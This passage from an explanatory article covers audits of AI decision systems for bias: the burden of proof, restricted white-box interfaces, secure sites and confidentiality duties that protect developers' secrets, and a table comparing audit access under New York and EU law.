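Cen and Alur also point out that the law must decide who bears the burden of proof. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the starting assumption corresponds to a legal presumption. In the city's résumé example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. That sample is too small to overturn a presumption that the tool is fair, so the tool passes if the law presumes fairness. It is also too small to prove that the ratio is at least 0.8, so the tool fails if the vendor has to prove it. More access to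 the model's internals would not determine which presumption to use.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers have good reasons to be careful with access. Someone who copies the weights of a commercial model has more or less copied the product, and can remove its safeguards. Training data may contain medical records or job applications. An auditor who works for competing companies could carry ideas from one to another, even without copying a file.

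Some of the resistance is less convincing. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. It may well be true of performance, but an authority may also want to know why a system treats two groups differently.

Casper and colleagues propose a restricted interface that gives what they call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. For the gender audit of a loan model, it might work like this:

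1. The auditor writes a program that extracts the gender vector, applies it to each test applicant and calculates the sensitivity score.
2. The developer's server runs the program on the model.
3. The server returns the scores and keeps the weights and the full activations.

The developer would need to limit and log the results, because an auditor who could request unlimited activations might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. The auditor also needs assurance that the server is running the model customers use. Cryptographic proofs can provide this without revealing the weights, but they remain slow for large models.

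An auditor can also work at a secure site, which is a room or computer that the developer controls, and take away only agreed results. The pymetrics auditors worked in much this way on the company's virtual machine. A secure site suits training data that the developer is not allowed to send elsewhere, but it lets the developer watch what the auditor tries and perhaps prepare for the next test.

Legal duties can protect a developer's secrets where technical safeguards fall short. Casper and colleagues note that other industries already use such duties during audits. A contract or statute can forbid auditors to disclose what they learn, or to work for a competitor for a time. The AI Act already binds authorities and notified bodies to confidentiality. Such rules need an exception for the audit's findings, or a developer could use them to suppress a bad result.

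These arrangements make deeper access safer but cost money, so it is sensible to ask for them only when the question requires that access.

| Audit question | Access required | Does New York require the check? | What can an EU authority obtain for a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do selection rates differ between groups? | Real decisions and each person's group | Yes, though often with pooled data | Logs and test results, which may not record each person's group |
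| Do error rates differ between groups? | The same, plus who was qualified | No | The provider's test data and accuracy by group |
| Does changing only race or sex change the decision? | Black-box access | No | Results of its own tests on the system |
| Does a signal for race or sex inside the network affect the decision? | White-box access or a restricted interface | No | Source code as a last resort; access to weights is uncertain without a notified body |
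| Did biased records or labels contribute? | Training data and, ideally, independent labels | No | Training data, but not necessarily better labels |
| Who made the relevant choices, and what did they know? | Design documents, internal tests and interviews | No | The technical file and test reports |
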